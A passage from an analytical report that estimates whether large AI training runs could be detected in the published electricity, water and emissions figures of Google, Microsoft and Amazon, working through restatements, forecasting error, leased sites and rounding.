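The letter also gives Alphabet's electricity use and the emissions of the grids that supply it, which allows a rough conversion from emissions to electricity. The company-wide average is about 0.35 tons per megawatt-hour, and at that rate 555,000 tons correspond to 1.6 TWh. If the leased sites were all on grids like those Google uses in the Asia-Pacific region, which average about 0.50 tons per megawatt-hour, the total would be 1.1 TWh.

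Neither figure is a firm limit. The 555,000 tons also include emissions from producing fuel and from losses on power lines, so the actual electricity use should be somewhat lower for any given grid. But Google's grids in Europe, the Middle East and Africa average only 0.17 tons per MWh, and if every leased site were there, the overhead would be 3.2 TWh. A reasonable guess is between 1 and 2 TWh, but the figure depends too much on where the leased sites are to be precise.

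| Missing overhead | Share of Google's total | Compared with 100 MW for 90 days | Compared with 1 GW for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 TWh | 2.5% | 5.1 times | 0.51 times |
| 1.6 TWh | 3.7% | 7.4 times | 0.74 times |

The reporting category chosen for some cooling and lighting can therefore shift several times as much electricity as the smallest reference run uses. The effect on growth depends on whether Alphabet applied the same rule in earlier years, and the rule may be new. Google's report on 2024 did not include upstream leased assets, the scope 3 category that now contains this overhead, among the categories it considered relevant. EY notes that Alphabet accounted for the overhead separately "in 2025".

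The new rule doesn't easily explain the restatement of 2024. If Google had earlier included the overhead in its total, removing it to match the rule would have lowered the 2024 figure. But the restatement lowered data center electricity for 2024 by only about 0.18 TWh, while the overhead in 2025 was probably more than 1 TWh. For the rule to explain both numbers, leased sites would have had to grow enormously in one year. Google may never have counted most of the overhead in its electricity total, or other corrections may have hidden part of the change. The published growth rates aren't enough to determine what happened.

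The overhead also roughly indicates how much computing Google does in leased buildings. Where Alphabet has no PUE for a leased site, it uses an industry average from the Uptime Institute, which Brandt gives as 1.54. If every leased site had that PUE, 1.1 to 1.6 TWh of overhead would imply that the computing equipment used 2 to 3 TWh. If the PUE were a more efficient 1.3, the equipment would have used 3.7 to 5.3 TWh. In either case, Google's own buildings account for most of its 42.4 TWh of data center electricity.

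The total would include almost all the electricity used by a Gemini run in one of those buildings. In a leased building with a PUE of 1.54, 35% of the run's electricity would be overhead and therefore missing from the total. For the 100 MW run, the total would include 0.14 TWh and leave out 0.08 TWh.

### Where Google trains Gemini

Google spread the training run for Gemini 1.5 over more than one metropolitan area, so no single site's electricity use would equal that of such a run. An outsider would also struggle to add up the sites, because the schedules that EY reviewed list electricity by region, not by data center.

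They do give water use by location, for 40 named places. Several are close together, such as Council Bluffs in Iowa with Omaha and Papillion in Nebraska, or New Albany, Lockbourne and Lancaster in Ohio. Google could link sites this close together for a large run, but their location alone is not evidence that it trained Gemini there.

A data center's water use is a poor guide to its electricity use because sites differ greatly in how they cool their equipment, and Google's water figures exclude seawater. Council Bluffs accounted for 12.8% of the water that Google's data centers consumed in 2025. If it had used the same share of their electricity, it would have averaged about 620 MW. But the same method would give Hamina, in Finland, less than 0.2 MW, which is far too little for a large data center.

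The regional electricity figures are more useful because they limit where a very large Gemini run could have taken place, though they don't show how much power a run drew.

| Region | 2024, as first published (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Average power in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 23.23 | 32.15 | 3,670 MW |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 4.95 | 6.31 | 720 MW |
| Asia Pacific | 3.49 | 4.49 | 512 MW |
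| Latin America | 0.50 | 0.64 | 73 MW |

A 1 GW run for the whole of 2025 would have used more electricity than Google did in any region outside North America. A 90-day run at 1 GW would have been impossible in Latin America because it needed more than three times the electricity Google used there all year. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the 90-day run would have taken 34% of Google's electricity for the year, and everything else there would have had to use 16% less than in 2024. Google would have had to move a large part of the region's existing computing elsewhere or turn it over to the run.

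If Google kept a gigawatt run within one region, it would therefore probably choose North America, which also accounts for 78% of the company's growth in electricity use, measured against the original 2024 figures. The 90-day run would use 6.7% of Google's North American electricity and equal 24% of the region's growth, compared with 5.0% and 18% for the whole company. The year-long run would use 27% of the region's electricity and equal 98% of its growth.

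Regional totals make a training run somewhat easier to detect and can rule out some places. But they don't show whether Google used the additional 8.9 TWh in North America for one long run, many shorter ones or serving users.

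## Microsoft: six years of totals and figures for single locations

Microsoft publishes more detail than Google about where it uses electricity. Its 2026 figures include a company total, regional totals and figures for 29 locations. A training run that uses a tiny share of the company's electricity can use a large share of one location's, so the new figures allow a more detailed comparison, though only for some of Microsoft's locations.

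Microsoft's total was 37.0 TWh in fiscal 2025, an average of 4.2 GW. The series comes from its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report Data Fact Sheet* (2026). Microsoft's fiscal years end on June 30, so fiscal 2025 began in July 2024.

| Fiscal year | Company total (TWh) | Growth (TWh) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.77 | – | – |
| 2021 | 13.62 | 2.85 | 26.5% |
| 2022 | 18.15 | 4.53 | 33.3% |
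| 2023 | 23.57 | 5.41 | 29.8% |
| 2024 | 29.83 | 6.26 | 26.6% |
| 2025 | 37.03 | 7.20 | 24.1% |

Microsoft's electricity use has risen by a larger amount each year, but its growth rate has fallen since fiscal 2022. Google's growth rate rose over roughly the same period.

| Reference run | Share of the 37.0 TWh total | Size beside the 7.2 TWh of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW for 90 days | 0.58% | 3.0% |
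| 1 GW for 90 days | 5.8% | 30% |
| 1 GW for a year | 23.7% | 122% |

The year-long run uses more electricity than Microsoft added in fiscal 2025. If all of that use were new, the rest of the fleet must have used 1.6 TWh less than the year before, which is hard to believe of a company that was opening data centers. On the 70% assumption, the run adds 2.6 TWh and leaves 4.6 TWh of other growth, about what Microsoft added in fiscal 2022. Growth in everything else would have slowed markedly, but an outsider would see only the combined figure.

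On the same assumption, the 90-day run at 1 GW adds 0.65 TWh, or 9% of the growth. Whether an outsider could notice that addition depends on how accurately they could have predicted the total without the run.

### Predicting fiscal 2025 from the years before

Six comparable totals are enough for a simple test of forecast error. Suppose that someone knew the totals through fiscal 2024 and expected the next growth rate to equal the average of the four earlier ones, which is 29.0%:

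forecast = 29.83 TWh × 1.290 = 38.5 TWh

Microsoft used 37.0 TWh, about 1.5 TWh less than forecast. A 90-day training run drawing about 680 MW would also use about 1.5 TWh.

Someone looking for an unannounced run would look for higher electricity use than forecast, but Microsoft used less than forecast. If it had hosted one more 90-day run at 680 MW, and all of that run's electricity had added to Microsoft's total, the forecast would have been almost exactly right. An extra run at 1 GW would have pushed the total only 0.7 TWh above the forecast.

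Four growth rates are too few for a precise forecast. They range from 26.5% to 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. If they were independent draws from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the fifth would extend 11.5 percentage points either side of the average, which corresponds to a total of 35.1 to 41.9 TWh. The interval is so wide partly because four values give a poor estimate of the spread. To move the total from the middle of that interval to its edge, a 1 GW run would have to last about 140 days and use only electricity that Microsoft would not otherwise have used.

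It is also doubtful that the growth rates are independent draws, because growth had been slowing, and an average of past rates tends to be too high when that happens. For fiscal 2024, the same method (with three earlier rates) would have forecast 0.8 TWh too much, and the error nearly doubled the following year.

Other simple methods would have done better in fiscal 2025, and some of them extremely well.

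| Method | Forecast for fiscal 2025 (TWh) | Actual minus forecast (TWh) | Error as a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four earlier growth rates | 38.49 | −1.46 | 680 MW |
| Same growth rate as in fiscal 2024 | 37.76 | −0.73 | 340 MW |
| Same growth in TWh as in fiscal 2024 | 36.09 | +0.93 | 430 MW |
| Average of seven growth rates, from fiscal 2018 on | 36.99 | +0.03 | 15 MW |
| Growth in TWh increases by as much as it did in fiscal 2024 | 36.94 | +0.09 | 40 MW |

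The seven-rate average uses older totals from Microsoft's *Environmental Sustainability Report* for fiscal 2021. Electricity use grew by 16% to 19% a year from fiscal 2018 to 2020, so including those years lowers the average from 29.0% to 24.0%. That is almost exactly the fiscal 2025 rate, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the average combines three slow years with four fast ones and no year before 2025 was close to it.

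The last method would have been within 0.1 TWh for both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, because the yearly increase itself rose by between 0.85 and 0.93 TWh in each of the last three years. If Microsoft's growth were always that regular, even a 100 MW run would be larger than the method's usual error. But the method would have missed by 0.8 TWh for fiscal 2023, and anyone who tries five methods on one year has a good chance of finding one that fits. A smooth series doesn't rule out large runs either, because the trend would already include them if Microsoft's data centers hosted a similar amount of training every year.

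For fiscal 2026, the last method gives 45.2 TWh, and an average of the five known growth rates gives 47.4 TWh. The difference of 2.3 TWh is more than a 1 GW training run uses in 90 days. New construction could make either forecast wrong. According to S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company added 31 data centers in the last quarter of fiscal 2026. Sites that open so late in a year add little to that year's total but add a full year of electricity use to the next year's.

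Forecasting each region separately gives different results for fiscal 2025. With the four-rate average, Europe, the Middle East and Africa used 1.5 TWh less than predicted, after their use had grown by 44% the year before. North America used 0.33 TWh more than predicted, an excess slightly larger than the estimate for Grok 4's whole training run. This is weak evidence of a run that size, because the excess corresponds to only two percentage points of growth, and North America's growth rate had varied by five points over the previous four years.

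### The 29 locations

Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) introduces electricity and water figures for individual metropolitan areas. A location can be a city or a cluster of nearby sites, so one entry may cover several data centers. The electricity figures add up to 15.9 TWh, or 43% of the company's total.

The figures for single locations cover only data centers that Microsoft owns and operates. That leaves 21.1 TWh without a published location, and the gap varies widely by region. The table below counts Mexico as part of Latin America, and Australia and New Zealand as part of Asia.

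| Region | Fiscal 2025 total (TWh) | At listed locations (TWh) | Without a location (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20.90 | 11.68 | 9.22 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 9.98 | 3.54 | 6.43 |
| Asia | 5.49 | 0.70 | 4.79 |
| Latin America | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

Most of the 21.1 TWh without a location probably went to leased data centers. The total also includes offices, laboratories and some small locations that Microsoft owns, which used less than 1% of the electricity at its own data centers, or at most about 0.16 TWh. If the offices and laboratories used about as much as Google's offices and other facilities did (1.2 TWh), leased data centers used close to 20 TWh, more than the ones Microsoft owns. S&P Global notes that leasing from other companies is a growing part of Microsoft's strategy, so the share without a location could increase.

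Figures for single locations, where they exist, are much more informative than the company total. Boydton, Virginia, used the most electricity of any listed location, followed by Des Moines, Iowa. Phoenix, Arizona, was eighth.

| Location | Fiscal 2025 (TWh) | Average power | Share for 100 MW, 90 days | Share for 1 GW, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boydton | 3.11 | 355 MW | 6.9% | 69% |
| Des Moines | 2.15 | 246 MW | 10.0% | 100.4% |
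| Phoenix | 0.95 | 109 MW | 22.6% | 226% |
| All of Microsoft | 37.03 | 4,227 MW | 0.58% | 5.8% |

The 100 MW run's share of electricity use is 39 times as large for Microsoft's Phoenix location as for the company as a whole. While it lasted, the run would have drawn almost as much power as the location did on average.

It is close to impossible that a one-gigawatt training run took place at any one of these locations in fiscal 2025. A 90-day run would have used slightly more electricity than Microsoft's Des Moines location used all year, and only Boydton used more than Des Moines. At Boydton, the run would have left 0.95 TWh for everything else that year, an average of only 109 MW. Microsoft would have needed more than a gigawatt of capacity there and left most of it unused for the other nine months.

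The figures are less decisive for smaller runs. A run that drew 300 MW for 90 days would have used 0.65 TWh, or 21% of Boydton's electricity. That would be a large change at Boydton, but the 2026 edition gives location figures for only one year, so nobody can yet calculate how much a location's electricity use grew. The next edition should make this possible. Even then, ordinary growth could be mistaken for a run. If Phoenix's electricity use grew at the company's rate of 24%, it would rise by 0.23 TWh, slightly more than the 100 MW run would have used.

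Figures for single locations also can't rule out a run spread across several sites or one in a leased building. In North America alone, the 9.2 TWh without a location is more than four times what a 90-day run at 1 GW would use.

None of the 29 locations is in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site to reach 2.3 GW of computing equipment in 2028. Fairwater would use about 17.7 TWh a year if its average draw were three-quarters of capacity and its PUE matched the 1.17 average that S&P Global reports for Microsoft. That is more than all 29 locations together used in fiscal 2025. If Microsoft keeps publishing these figures and counts Fairwater among the data centers it owns, outsiders will be able to estimate how heavily the site is used, but not which workloads it runs.

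### Testing, estimates and review

The location figures also exclude commissioning, the testing of a new data center before it goes into service. Operators may run equipment at high power during these tests, so a large site can use a lot of electricity before it appears in the table. Testing 300 MW of equipment at half load for 30 days would use 0.11 TWh, half as much as the smallest reference run. Microsoft states this exclusion only for the location figures, so the company total may include electricity used for commissioning.

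Some of the figures are also estimates. When Microsoft lacks measured data for a data center, it multiplies the site's capacity in megawatts by a coefficient. Depending on the type of building, it may use floor space instead. Capacity is the better basis for a data center, but an estimate based on it doesn't change with the chips' workload.

If Microsoft leased a 200 MW data center, had no meter readings from it and assumed that it ran at 60% of capacity, it would estimate the site's use at 1.05 TWh a year. If training kept the site at 75% instead, the site would actually use 1.31 TWh. Microsoft's reported total would then omit 0.26 TWh, more than a 100 MW run uses in 90 days. The estimate can also be too high, because Microsoft would use the same figure for a site that was half empty.

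Microsoft doesn't publish how much of its electricity use it estimates rather than measures. Data seems most likely to be missing for leased buildings, because a landlord may hold the meter readings, and those buildings probably account for more than half of the total. If Microsoft had estimated a quarter of the 21.1 TWh and been 10% off, the error would be 0.53 TWh.

Microsoft's total should include the overhead electricity at leased data centers, which Google's appears to leave out. Microsoft counts leased assets in scopes 1 and 2 and considers the scope 3 category for them not relevant, so its total would include all the electricity used by a run in a leased building, if Microsoft has the data.

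The accounting firm Deloitte & Touche reviewed the company total for fiscal 2025 and gave limited assurance. Its review did not cover the regional and location figures, which are the most useful for narrowing down where a run could have taken place.

### OpenAI's training in Microsoft's total

OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft and other companies. The fact sheet doesn't mention OpenAI, so an outsider has to work out from the accounting rule which OpenAI runs are included in Microsoft's totals. The rule is operational control, and Microsoft includes the owned and leased data centers it manages, so its totals include customers' runs there.

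| Where OpenAI trains | Counted in Microsoft's total? | Location published? |
|---|---|---|
| A data center that Microsoft owns and operates | Yes | Yes, unless the location is very small |
| A building that Microsoft leases, with Microsoft operating the servers | Yes | No |
| Another company's servers, from which Microsoft buys computing | Probably not | No |
| A data center that OpenAI rents from another company | No | No |

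The third case is the least certain because it depends on contracts that outsiders rarely see. If another company owns and runs the servers and sells Microsoft their output, the arrangement resembles a purchased service, and Microsoft would count the emissions in scope 3. If the contract gives Microsoft control of the equipment, the arrangement resembles a lease, and the electricity belongs in Microsoft's total. Stargate Abilene, the large Texas site that OpenAI uses, is an example of the fourth case, so a run there adds nothing to Microsoft's figures.

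OpenAI's disclosed capacity gives a rough upper limit on how much its work could have contributed. If that capacity grew at a constant percentage rate between the year-end figures given earlier, it averaged about 0.64 GW during Microsoft's fiscal 2025. At three-quarters of capacity, OpenAI would have used about 4.2 TWh that year.

If OpenAI had used all of that electricity in buildings that Microsoft operates, it would have accounted for 11% of Microsoft's total. The real share was lower to the extent that OpenAI used other suppliers. If final training runs took at most about an eighth of OpenAI's electricity, as in the earlier estimate for 2025, together they used no more than about 0.5 TWh, which is 1.4% of Microsoft's total and about a third of the error in the four-rate forecast.

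These figures depend on several rough assumptions, but OpenAI's final runs would match that error only if the figures were wrong by a factor of three. The estimate is also for a year when OpenAI's average capacity was about a third of what it reached by the end of 2025.

Microsoft's total doesn't necessarily grow when OpenAI does, though. When OpenAI moves a run to another company's data center, Microsoft's figures no longer include it, even if it uses as much electricity as before. Microsoft can then give the chips that run had used to other customers, so its total may hardly change.

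### A year that ends in June

A run that continues from June into July is split between two of Microsoft's annual reports. A 90-day run at 1 GW that began on May 15, 2025, would have used 1.13 TWh in fiscal 2025 and 1.03 TWh in fiscal 2026. Its gross share of the fiscal 2025 total would have been 3.0%, compared with 5.8% if the whole run had fallen within that year. Its share of the fiscal 2026 total would have been even smaller, since the total was growing. The same run starting in December would fall within one of Microsoft's years but be split between two of Google's.

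The different calendars also distort comparisons between companies. S&P Global labels the 37.0 TWh as electricity use in 2025, but half of it dates from 2024. If Microsoft's use grew by another 24% in fiscal 2026, averaging the two fiscal years gives about 41.5 TWh for calendar 2025, a little below Google's 43.6 TWh. Using the fiscal 2025 figure would therefore understate Microsoft's electricity use in calendar 2025 and overstate a run's share of it.

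Microsoft's totals also come out long after the year they cover. Deloitte dated its review of fiscal 2025 July 9, 2026, more than a year after the period ended. On the same schedule, a run that started in July 2026 would first affect a published total in mid-2028, as would OpenAI's training pauses later that summer.

### How often Microsoft has changed its past totals

Like Google, Microsoft recalculates earlier years' figures after significant changes or corrections. Comparing successive editions of its report shows how much these recalculations have changed the electricity figures. The edition labeled 2022 covers fiscal 2022 and the one labeled 2024 covers fiscal 2023, so the comparison skips no fiscal year.

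| Fiscal year | First published (TWh) | 2022 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.24 | 10.77 | 10.77 | 10.77 | 10.77 |
| 2021 | 12.97 | 13.62 | 13.62 | 13.62 | 13.62 |
| 2022 | 18.15 | 18.15 | 18.15 | 18.15 | 18.15 |
| 2023 | 23.57 | – | 23.57 | 23.57 | 23.57 |
| 2024 | 29.83 | – | – | 29.83 | 29.83 |

Microsoft restated its totals only once, in its *2022 Environmental Sustainability Report Data Fact Sheet* (2022). After identifying previously unreported electricity use at some leased data centers, it raised the totals for fiscal 2020 and 2021 by 0.53 and 0.65 TWh, or about 5% each. A 90-day training run would have to draw about 300 MW to use 0.65 TWh.

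The correction hardly changed the growth rate for fiscal 2021, which went from 26.6% to 26.5%, because Microsoft had left out a similar share of its electricity in fiscal 2020 and 2021. But subtracting the original fiscal 2021 total from the new fiscal 2022 total would have shown growth of 5.2 TWh, or 40%, instead of the 4.5 TWh, or 33%, found with the corrected figure. The difference of about 0.7 TWh could easily be mistaken for the electricity used by a large training run.

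Microsoft's *2024 Environmental Sustainability Report Data Fact Sheet* (2024), its *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report Data Fact Sheet* (2025) and the 2026 edition all repeat the earlier electricity totals to the megawatt-hour. This is a better record than Google's, which probably includes a restatement of about 1% for 2024 alone. Microsoft's totals could still be inaccurate, since a company restates only the errors it finds and considers significant.

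Microsoft's water figures show that its reported totals can change considerably. The 2024 and 2025 editions gave water withdrawals of 12,951 million liters for fiscal 2023. The 2026 edition gives 9,666 million, a quarter less, after Microsoft changed how it estimates past years and added volumes it had missed. Accountants had given limited assurance on the original figure. A correction of that size to the electricity total is unlikely, because electricity is easier to meter than water and most of Microsoft's sites don't meter the water they discharge.

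Microsoft can also change what it counts without revising earlier totals. The company bought the game publisher Activision Blizzard King in October 2023, during fiscal 2024, and its policy is to include an acquisition from the following year. It adjusted earlier water figures and some emissions figures for the purchase, but not the electricity totals. Any electricity use that Activision added therefore appears as growth in fiscal 2025. The amount is probably small, but Microsoft has not published it.

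Microsoft also does not publish the threshold at which it restates a total. It mentioned a threshold in 2022, when it added waste from its subsidiary GitHub but did not revise earlier years because the amounts were too small. The electricity corrections of about 5% were evidently above the threshold. Microsoft might never correct a 1% error in the fiscal 2025 total, which would be 0.37 TWh, more than the estimate for Grok 4.

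## Amazon: a total that has to be inferred

Amazon owns the world's largest cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), but doesn't publish how much electricity it uses. Its sustainability report for 2025, published in July 2026, gives the average PUE of its data centers (1.14), the emissions from the electricity it bought and the share of its electricity it matched with renewable energy (100%). Neither this report nor the shorter version for AWS gives a total in megawatt-hours. Outsiders have to estimate the total from other disclosures, and the most useful ones are about water.

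### Figures that could be mistaken for an electricity total

Amazon must have a total, because it needs one to calculate the 100%:

renewable percentage = (output of Amazon's renewable projects + renewable electricity from local grids) ÷ electricity Amazon used

EY reviewed the result in May 2026. Its letter omits the numerator and denominator but describes what the denominator covers. Amazon counts electricity used under its operational control at data centers, warehouses, offices and shops such as Whole Foods, and for charging delivery vans at its sites. It relies mainly on meters and invoices. Where it can't obtain a data center's actual use, it estimates from similar operations and adjusts for differences in equipment, so even the unpublished total has reporting errors.

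New Energy World's *Big tech counts the energy costs of AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's electricity demand rose by 35% in 2025. The figure in Amazon's report is a 34% rise in emissions from purchased electricity, from 2.80 to 3.74 million metric tons. Amazon takes its renewable energy purchases into account when calculating these emissions, so they don't necessarily track electricity use. They fell by 49% between 2019 and 2024, while Amazon was expanding. At 0.35 tons per megawatt-hour, the average for Google's grids, 3.74 million tons would correspond to only 10.7 TWh, which is less than AWS probably uses in Virginia alone.

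Amazon's report lists "131,000 GW-hours (GWh) of carbon-free energy production annually" as an achievement for 2025. This is probably the expected yearly output of every project Amazon has contracted, including unfinished ones. Amazon's *Renewable Energy Methodology* (2025) describes an earlier figure of 91,000 GWh as what its projects should generate "once operational", which it says takes two to three years. The newer total, 131 TWh, is also about what the whole portfolio of about 42 GW would produce in a year at 36% of capacity, a plausible average for a mix of solar, wind and some nuclear power. The total doesn't measure Amazon's electricity use in 2025 or what its projects generated that year.

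At least one energy figure in the report must be wrong. Amazon lists its rooftop solar projects as having a capacity of 42 megawatts and a yearly output of 454,000 megawatt-hours, but even running at full capacity all year, they would produce only 368,000 megawatt-hours.

### From water to electricity

In June 2026, Amazon announced that its data centers had withdrawn about 2.5 billion gallons of water (9.46 billion liters) in 2025 and had used 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour. Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers* notes that Amazon had never disclosed the total before. Dividing one figure by the other gives an estimate of electricity use:

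computing load = 9.46 billion liters ÷ 0.12 liters per kWh = about 79 TWh

data center electricity = 79 TWh × 1.14 = about 90 TWh

The second step is necessary because Amazon's *Water Positive Methodology* (2026) defines the efficiency figure as water withdrawn per kilowatt-hour of IT load, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. News articles often describe it as water per kilowatt-hour of electricity consumed, and anyone who took that literally would stop at 79 TWh and leave out 11 TWh of cooling and other overhead. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a summary of research that AWS funded, uses the same definition. It also includes the reverse calculation for Google, which publishes its water and electricity totals but no efficiency figure.

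An estimate of 90 TWh corresponds to an average draw of 10.3 GW, about twice Google's. The estimate excludes Amazon's warehouses, shops and offices because it is based on a water total that, according to Trellis' *Behind Amazon’s industry-leading water efficiency score*, covers only AWS.

Rounding alone makes the estimate imprecise. An efficiency reported as 0.12 could be anywhere from 0.115 to 0.125, and a water total reported as 2.5 billion gallons could be anywhere from 2.45 to 2.55 billion. The electricity total could therefore be anywhere from about 85 to 96 TWh. That spread of about 11 TWh is more than the 8.76 TWh that a constant one-gigawatt load uses in a year. Amazon's July report gives the water total as 9.4 billion liters, which lowers the top of the range to about 94 TWh. Amazon also reports that efficiency has improved 20% since 2024 and 52% since 2021, but these percentages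 don't narrow the range further because the rounded efficiency figures produce exactly the same ones.

The water total is partly an estimate. According to Amazon's *AWS Customer Water Withdrawals Methodology* (2026), AWS uses utility bills, meters and reports from other operators, and standard estimates where it has none of these. The 2025 total also leaves out water for toilets, taps and similar uses at sites AWS controls but neither owns nor leases. AWS puts this at less than 3% of its water use and will include it in its checked figures from 2026. An outsider who repeated the calculation next year could mistake the added water for almost 3 TWh of growth in electricity use, more than a 1 GW training run uses in 90 days.

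### Whether both water figures cover the same sites

The division is valid only if the water total and the efficiency figure cover the same data centers, and they probably don't. The total of 9.4 billion liters covers "leased, owned, and shared" sites. *Amazon Says Its Data Centers Use 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water* (Day and Ma, 2026) reports that the efficiency figure covers only sites that AWS owns or leases, and excludes colocation, where Amazon rents space in a data center that another company runs. Colocation sites provided about a fifth of Amazon's computing power in 2024.

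If they also accounted for a fifth of the computing load in 2025, the estimate depends heavily on how much water they used:

| Water use at colocation sites (liters per kWh) | Computing load (TWh) | Data center electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 112 |
| 0.12, same as AWS's own sites | 79 | 90 |
| 0.27, Microsoft's average | 63 | 72 |
| 0.84, industry average | 36 | 41 |

All four rows use Amazon's PUE of 1.14. Colocation sites probably have a higher PUE, but the effect is small compared with the differences between the rows.

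The last row is extreme because it implies that colocation sites used almost two-thirds of the water while doing a fifth of the computing. The industry average is also uncertain. Amazon's *Water stewardship* page derives it from a published estimate that data centers consume 0.56 liters per kilowatt-hour, mostly through evaporation, and adds 50% for water that they withdraw and then discharge. But colocation sites could easily use more water than AWS's own data centers, which AWS designed to run without water for most of the year. A total of 60 to 90 TWh therefore seems more likely than one above 90.

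### Capacity as a check

An estimate of Amazon's capacity also suggests that 90 TWh may be too high. S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) reports, citing 451 Research, that Amazon had itself built more than 7.2 GW of computing capacity by the first quarter of 2026. At full power all year, 7.2 GW would use 63 TWh before cooling, compared with the 79 TWh inferred from water. At three-quarters of full power it would use 47 TWh, and Amazon didn't have all of that capacity throughout 2025.

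Other buildings would have to account for the remaining 32 TWh or more. They could if the count of self-built capacity leaves out ordinary leased buildings. Oladimeji (2026), in *Amazon Data Centers Consumed 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water in 2025*, reports that AWS leased about as much data center and office space in 2025 as the 28.4 million square feet it owned. If the count instead covers everything except colocation, the 47 TWh would be four-fifths of the computing load, and the total including overhead would be about 67 TWh. Without knowing which buildings 451 Research counted, an outsider can't choose between 67 and 90 TWh.

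### Growth since 2024

Amazon has not published a water total for 2024. It says the sites it owns and operates directly withdrew 2% less water in 2025 than in 2024. If the same was true of all its data centers, they withdrew 9.66 billion liters in 2024. Dividing that by the 2024 efficiency of 0.15 liters per kilowatt-hour gives a computing load of 64 TWh, so the load grew by about 14.5 TWh, or 23%, in 2025.

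Rounding affects this difference much more than it affects either year's total. With efficiencies of 0.145 to 0.155 for 2024 and 0.115 to 0.125 for 2025, growth could be from 9 to 20 TWh. Allowing for a fall in water use across all sites of 0 to 4%, and for rounding in the 2025 total, widens the range to 8 to 22 TWh. Cooling and other overhead raise that to about 9 to 25 TWh of electricity.

A year-long run at 1 GW could therefore use between about a third and all of the growth in Amazon's electricity use. The range for that growth is 16 TWh wide, more than seven times what a 1 GW run uses in 90 days. The range also assumes that the colocation problem affects both years equally. If Amazon moved work from colocation sites to its own between 2024 and 2025, the error in the inferred growth could be larger than the range suggests.

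Amazon says it added more data center capacity in 2025 than any other company, including more than 1.2 GW in the fourth quarter. If that 1.2 GW came online evenly during the quarter and drew three-quarters of its capacity, it used about 1 TWh in 2025 and will use 7.9 TWh in 2026. The buildings added in that one quarter would then raise Amazon's electricity use by 6.9 TWh from 2025 to 2026, which is more than three 90-day training runs at 1 GW would use.

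Amazon probably didn't build at that pace throughout 2024 and 2025. Adding 1.2 GW every quarter would have raised its average draw by about 3.6 GW from one year to the next, while the inferred growth is equivalent to 1.0–2.8 GW. New data centers may also have taken time to fill with working equipment.

### The reference runs beside the inferred total

| Reference run | Share if the total is 41 TWh | Share if it is 90 TWh | Share if it is 112 TWh |
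|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW for 90 days | 0.53% | 0.24% | 0.19% |
| 1 GW for 90 days | 5.3% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1 GW for a year | 21% | 9.7% | 7.8% |

With the 90 TWh estimate, each run's share is about half what it would be at Google. With the lowest estimate, Amazon's data centers use slightly less electricity than Google's, so each share is slightly larger. Including the electricity used by Amazon's warehouses and shops would reduce all the shares, but Amazon doesn't disclose how much they use.

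The size of a run matters less for Amazon than for Google or Microsoft, because they publish their total electricity use and Amazon's has to be estimated. Raising the assumed water use at colocation sites from 0.12 to 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour changes the estimate by 18 TWh, twice what the year-long run uses.

### Virginia and Oregon

AWS publishes water totals for some US states and efficiency figures for its data center regions there. Applying the same method to AWS's *Virginia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) and *Oregon Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives estimates for two much smaller parts of the fleet.

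| State | Water withdrawn in 2025 (million liters) | Liters per kWh | PUE | Inferred electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 996 | 0.06 | 1.15 | 17.6–20.8 |
| Oregon | 914 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 8.2–8.9 |

A 1 GW run lasting 90 days would use about 11% of the Virginia total or 25% of the Oregon one. But rounding affects the result more when the efficiency figure is lower. At 0.06 liters per kilowatt-hour, it can change the result by about 8% either way, which makes the range for Virginia 3.2 TWh wide, more than the run would use.

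Growth is even harder to estimate. According to Amazon, water use in Northern Virginia fell by 42% in 2025, and the region's water-efficiency figure fell from 0.12 to 0.06. If the 42% applies to the whole state, the computing load there grew by between 0.4 and 4.4 TWh. A 90-day run at 1 GW, with a computing load of 1.9 TWh, could equal anywhere from nearly half of that growth to several times it.

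The state estimates may also have the same flaw as the global one, because the efficiency figures are for data centers that AWS operates and the water totals may include others. In Oregon, local electricity sales could be a separate check. Umatilla Electric Cooperative supplies AWS in two counties there, and CoBank reports that data centers make up 80–85% of the cooperative's load. The cooperative's yearly sales would give an upper limit on how much electricity AWS bought from it.

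### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is the computing cluster AWS built for Anthropic using Amazon's Trainium chips. Its main site is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Epoch AI estimates 1,037 MW of computing equipment as of November 2026. If that equipment draws three-quarters of its capacity and the site has Amazon's average PUE, the site would average about 890 MW and use 7.8 TWh in a full year. That is 8.6% of the 90 TWh estimate, though the site would have used less in 2025, when it was still growing. Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, gives a range of 5.5 to 10.9 TWh for a full year.

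This electricity counts toward Amazon's total because AWS operates the data center, even though Anthropic decides what to train. Electricity for Anthropic's computing at Colossus 2 is excluded because SpaceXAI runs that site. If a single Anthropic run used both sites, its electricity would be split between the two companies. Amazon doesn't publish its total, so outsiders couldn't see its part of that run there, or any drop in electricity use from Anthropic's delay in training its next model.

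A run at New Carlisle would probably not show up in the water figures either. An AWS fact sheet for Mexico gives an average of 0.08 liters per kilowatt-hour for its North American data centers. At that rate, a 1 GW run lasting 90 days would use about 150 million liters of water. If Amazon's unrounded figures for 2025 were 2.5 billion gallons and 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour, adding the run would change them to 2.54 billion and 0.119. After rounding, Amazon would publish the same figures as without the run, so the estimate would still be 90 TWh.

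## Meta: the smallest fleet of the four

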